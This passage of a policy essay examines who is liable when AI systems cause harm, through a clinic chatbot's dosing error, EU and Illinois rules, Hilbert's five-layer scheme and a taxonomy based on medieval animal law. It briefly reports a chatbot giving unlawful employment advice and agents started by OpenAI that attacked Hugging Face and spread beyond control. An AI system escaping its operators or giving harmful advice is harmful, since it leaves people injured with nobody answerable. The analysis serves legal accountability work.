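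If Article 25 has made each of the 100 clinics the provider of its own chatbot, each has to monitor its own, and the Act doesn't clearly require anyone to combine their reports. The developer could combine them, but it no longer counts as the provider of any of these systems. Makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks must monitor them and report incidents, but a dosing error in a few clinics would probably not qualify. This is a good reason to buy a specialist's product, because one provider would then receive every clinic's reports.

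Monitoring can also produce evidence against whoever does it. Reed and colleagues observe that an organisation that checks very little can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that checks thoroughly has to act on what it finds and may have documented its own breach. The Product Liability Directive partly corrects this by letting courts presume a defect when a product lacks legally required logging. But the presumption doesn't cover other records, so a clinic that never compares the chatbot's answers with a reference book still has nothing to disclose.

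Illinois will require annual outside audits of some AI developers from 2028. A developer may release several updates between audits, so an audit that tested only the current version would miss the others. An auditor would learn more by examining how the developer decides that an update is fit to release. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators who are there all year could look at every update, but a developer can withdraw a voluntary promise, perhaps when the evaluators are finding the most. Neither the evaluators nor an auditor would be likely to see the clinic's instructions to its chatbot.

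### Hilbert's five layers

Some scholars would rather begin with decisions than with legal roles. Martin Hilbert, who studies communication at the University of California, Davis, traces a harm through five layers of human choice, as The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes. They are the objective that the developer sets, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions, and the care that people take of the system afterwards. At each layer, he would have a court ask:

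1. Whose decision was it?
2. Did it cause harm that they could have foreseen, and would a reasonable alternative have reduced the danger?
3. How should the law divide the responsibility?

In the clinic case, the developer chose the objective and the training. The clinic decided to use an office assistant for doses, and the nurse typed an ordinary question. Both organisations had a part in the later care, since the developer released the update and the clinic had no procedure for noticing it. The scheme treats this last layer as equal to the others. It is also fair to the nurse, because Hilbert distinguishes people who deliberately get round safeguards from those who come to harm in ordinary use.

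But the scheme can leave the patient without compensation. If the harm came from a combination of reasonable choices, as Reed and colleagues say it can, the answer to the second question may be "no" at all five layers, and even a careful inquiry would find no one at fault. The Product Liability Directive avoids this outcome by basing liability on whether the product was defective, so the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

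Hilbert recognises that supply chains make it hard to separate contributions. He draws on the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one company can be liable for the whole bill when nobody can divide the harm. He also mentions pooled insurance and the public fund that compensates people for vaccine injuries, and proposes that when foreseeable harm occurs, companies should have to show that they took enough care. These ideas are sensible, but they would provide most of the patient's compensation, and a legislature could adopt them without the five layers. The layers are more useful as a checklist for investigators, who might otherwise examine only the nurse's actions.

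### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held to account for them. Their model is medieval English law on animals, according to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, who gives examples of each kind:

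| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody clearly does |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

The owner of a Pomeranian corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. Pit bulls need closer regulation. The law mostly tolerates foxes, while medieval communities tried to get rid of wolves.

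The same model was low-risk (a "Pomeranian") when it drafted letters for the clinic and high-risk (a "pit bull") when it started advising on doses. The scheme therefore applies stricter rules to more dangerous uses. The division is less reliable in borderline cases. Farrar's account classes New York's business chatbot as low-risk, but the chatbot told employers that they could legally fire people for reporting sexual harassment, which could lead to workers losing their jobs. The scheme also gives little guidance on whether the developer or the clinic is the "owner", which a patient needs to know before he can sue.

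A more serious problem is that the law decides who owns a system, so when a system has no owner, the law is partly the cause. Farrar presents the July attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, in which a system has no owner. But OpenAI had started the agents involved, could have stopped the test, and has enough money to pay for the damage. If a system became ownerless when its company lost control of it, the company with the weakest controls would have the best chance of escaping responsibility.

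The scheme would work better if whoever released or ran a system remained its owner until someone else took over. Some agents would still have nobody to answer for them, such as those whose makers are bankrupt or impossible to find. The Product Liability Directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody left to sue, preferably without using public money. Without public money, developers would have to pay into the fund while they were still solvent.
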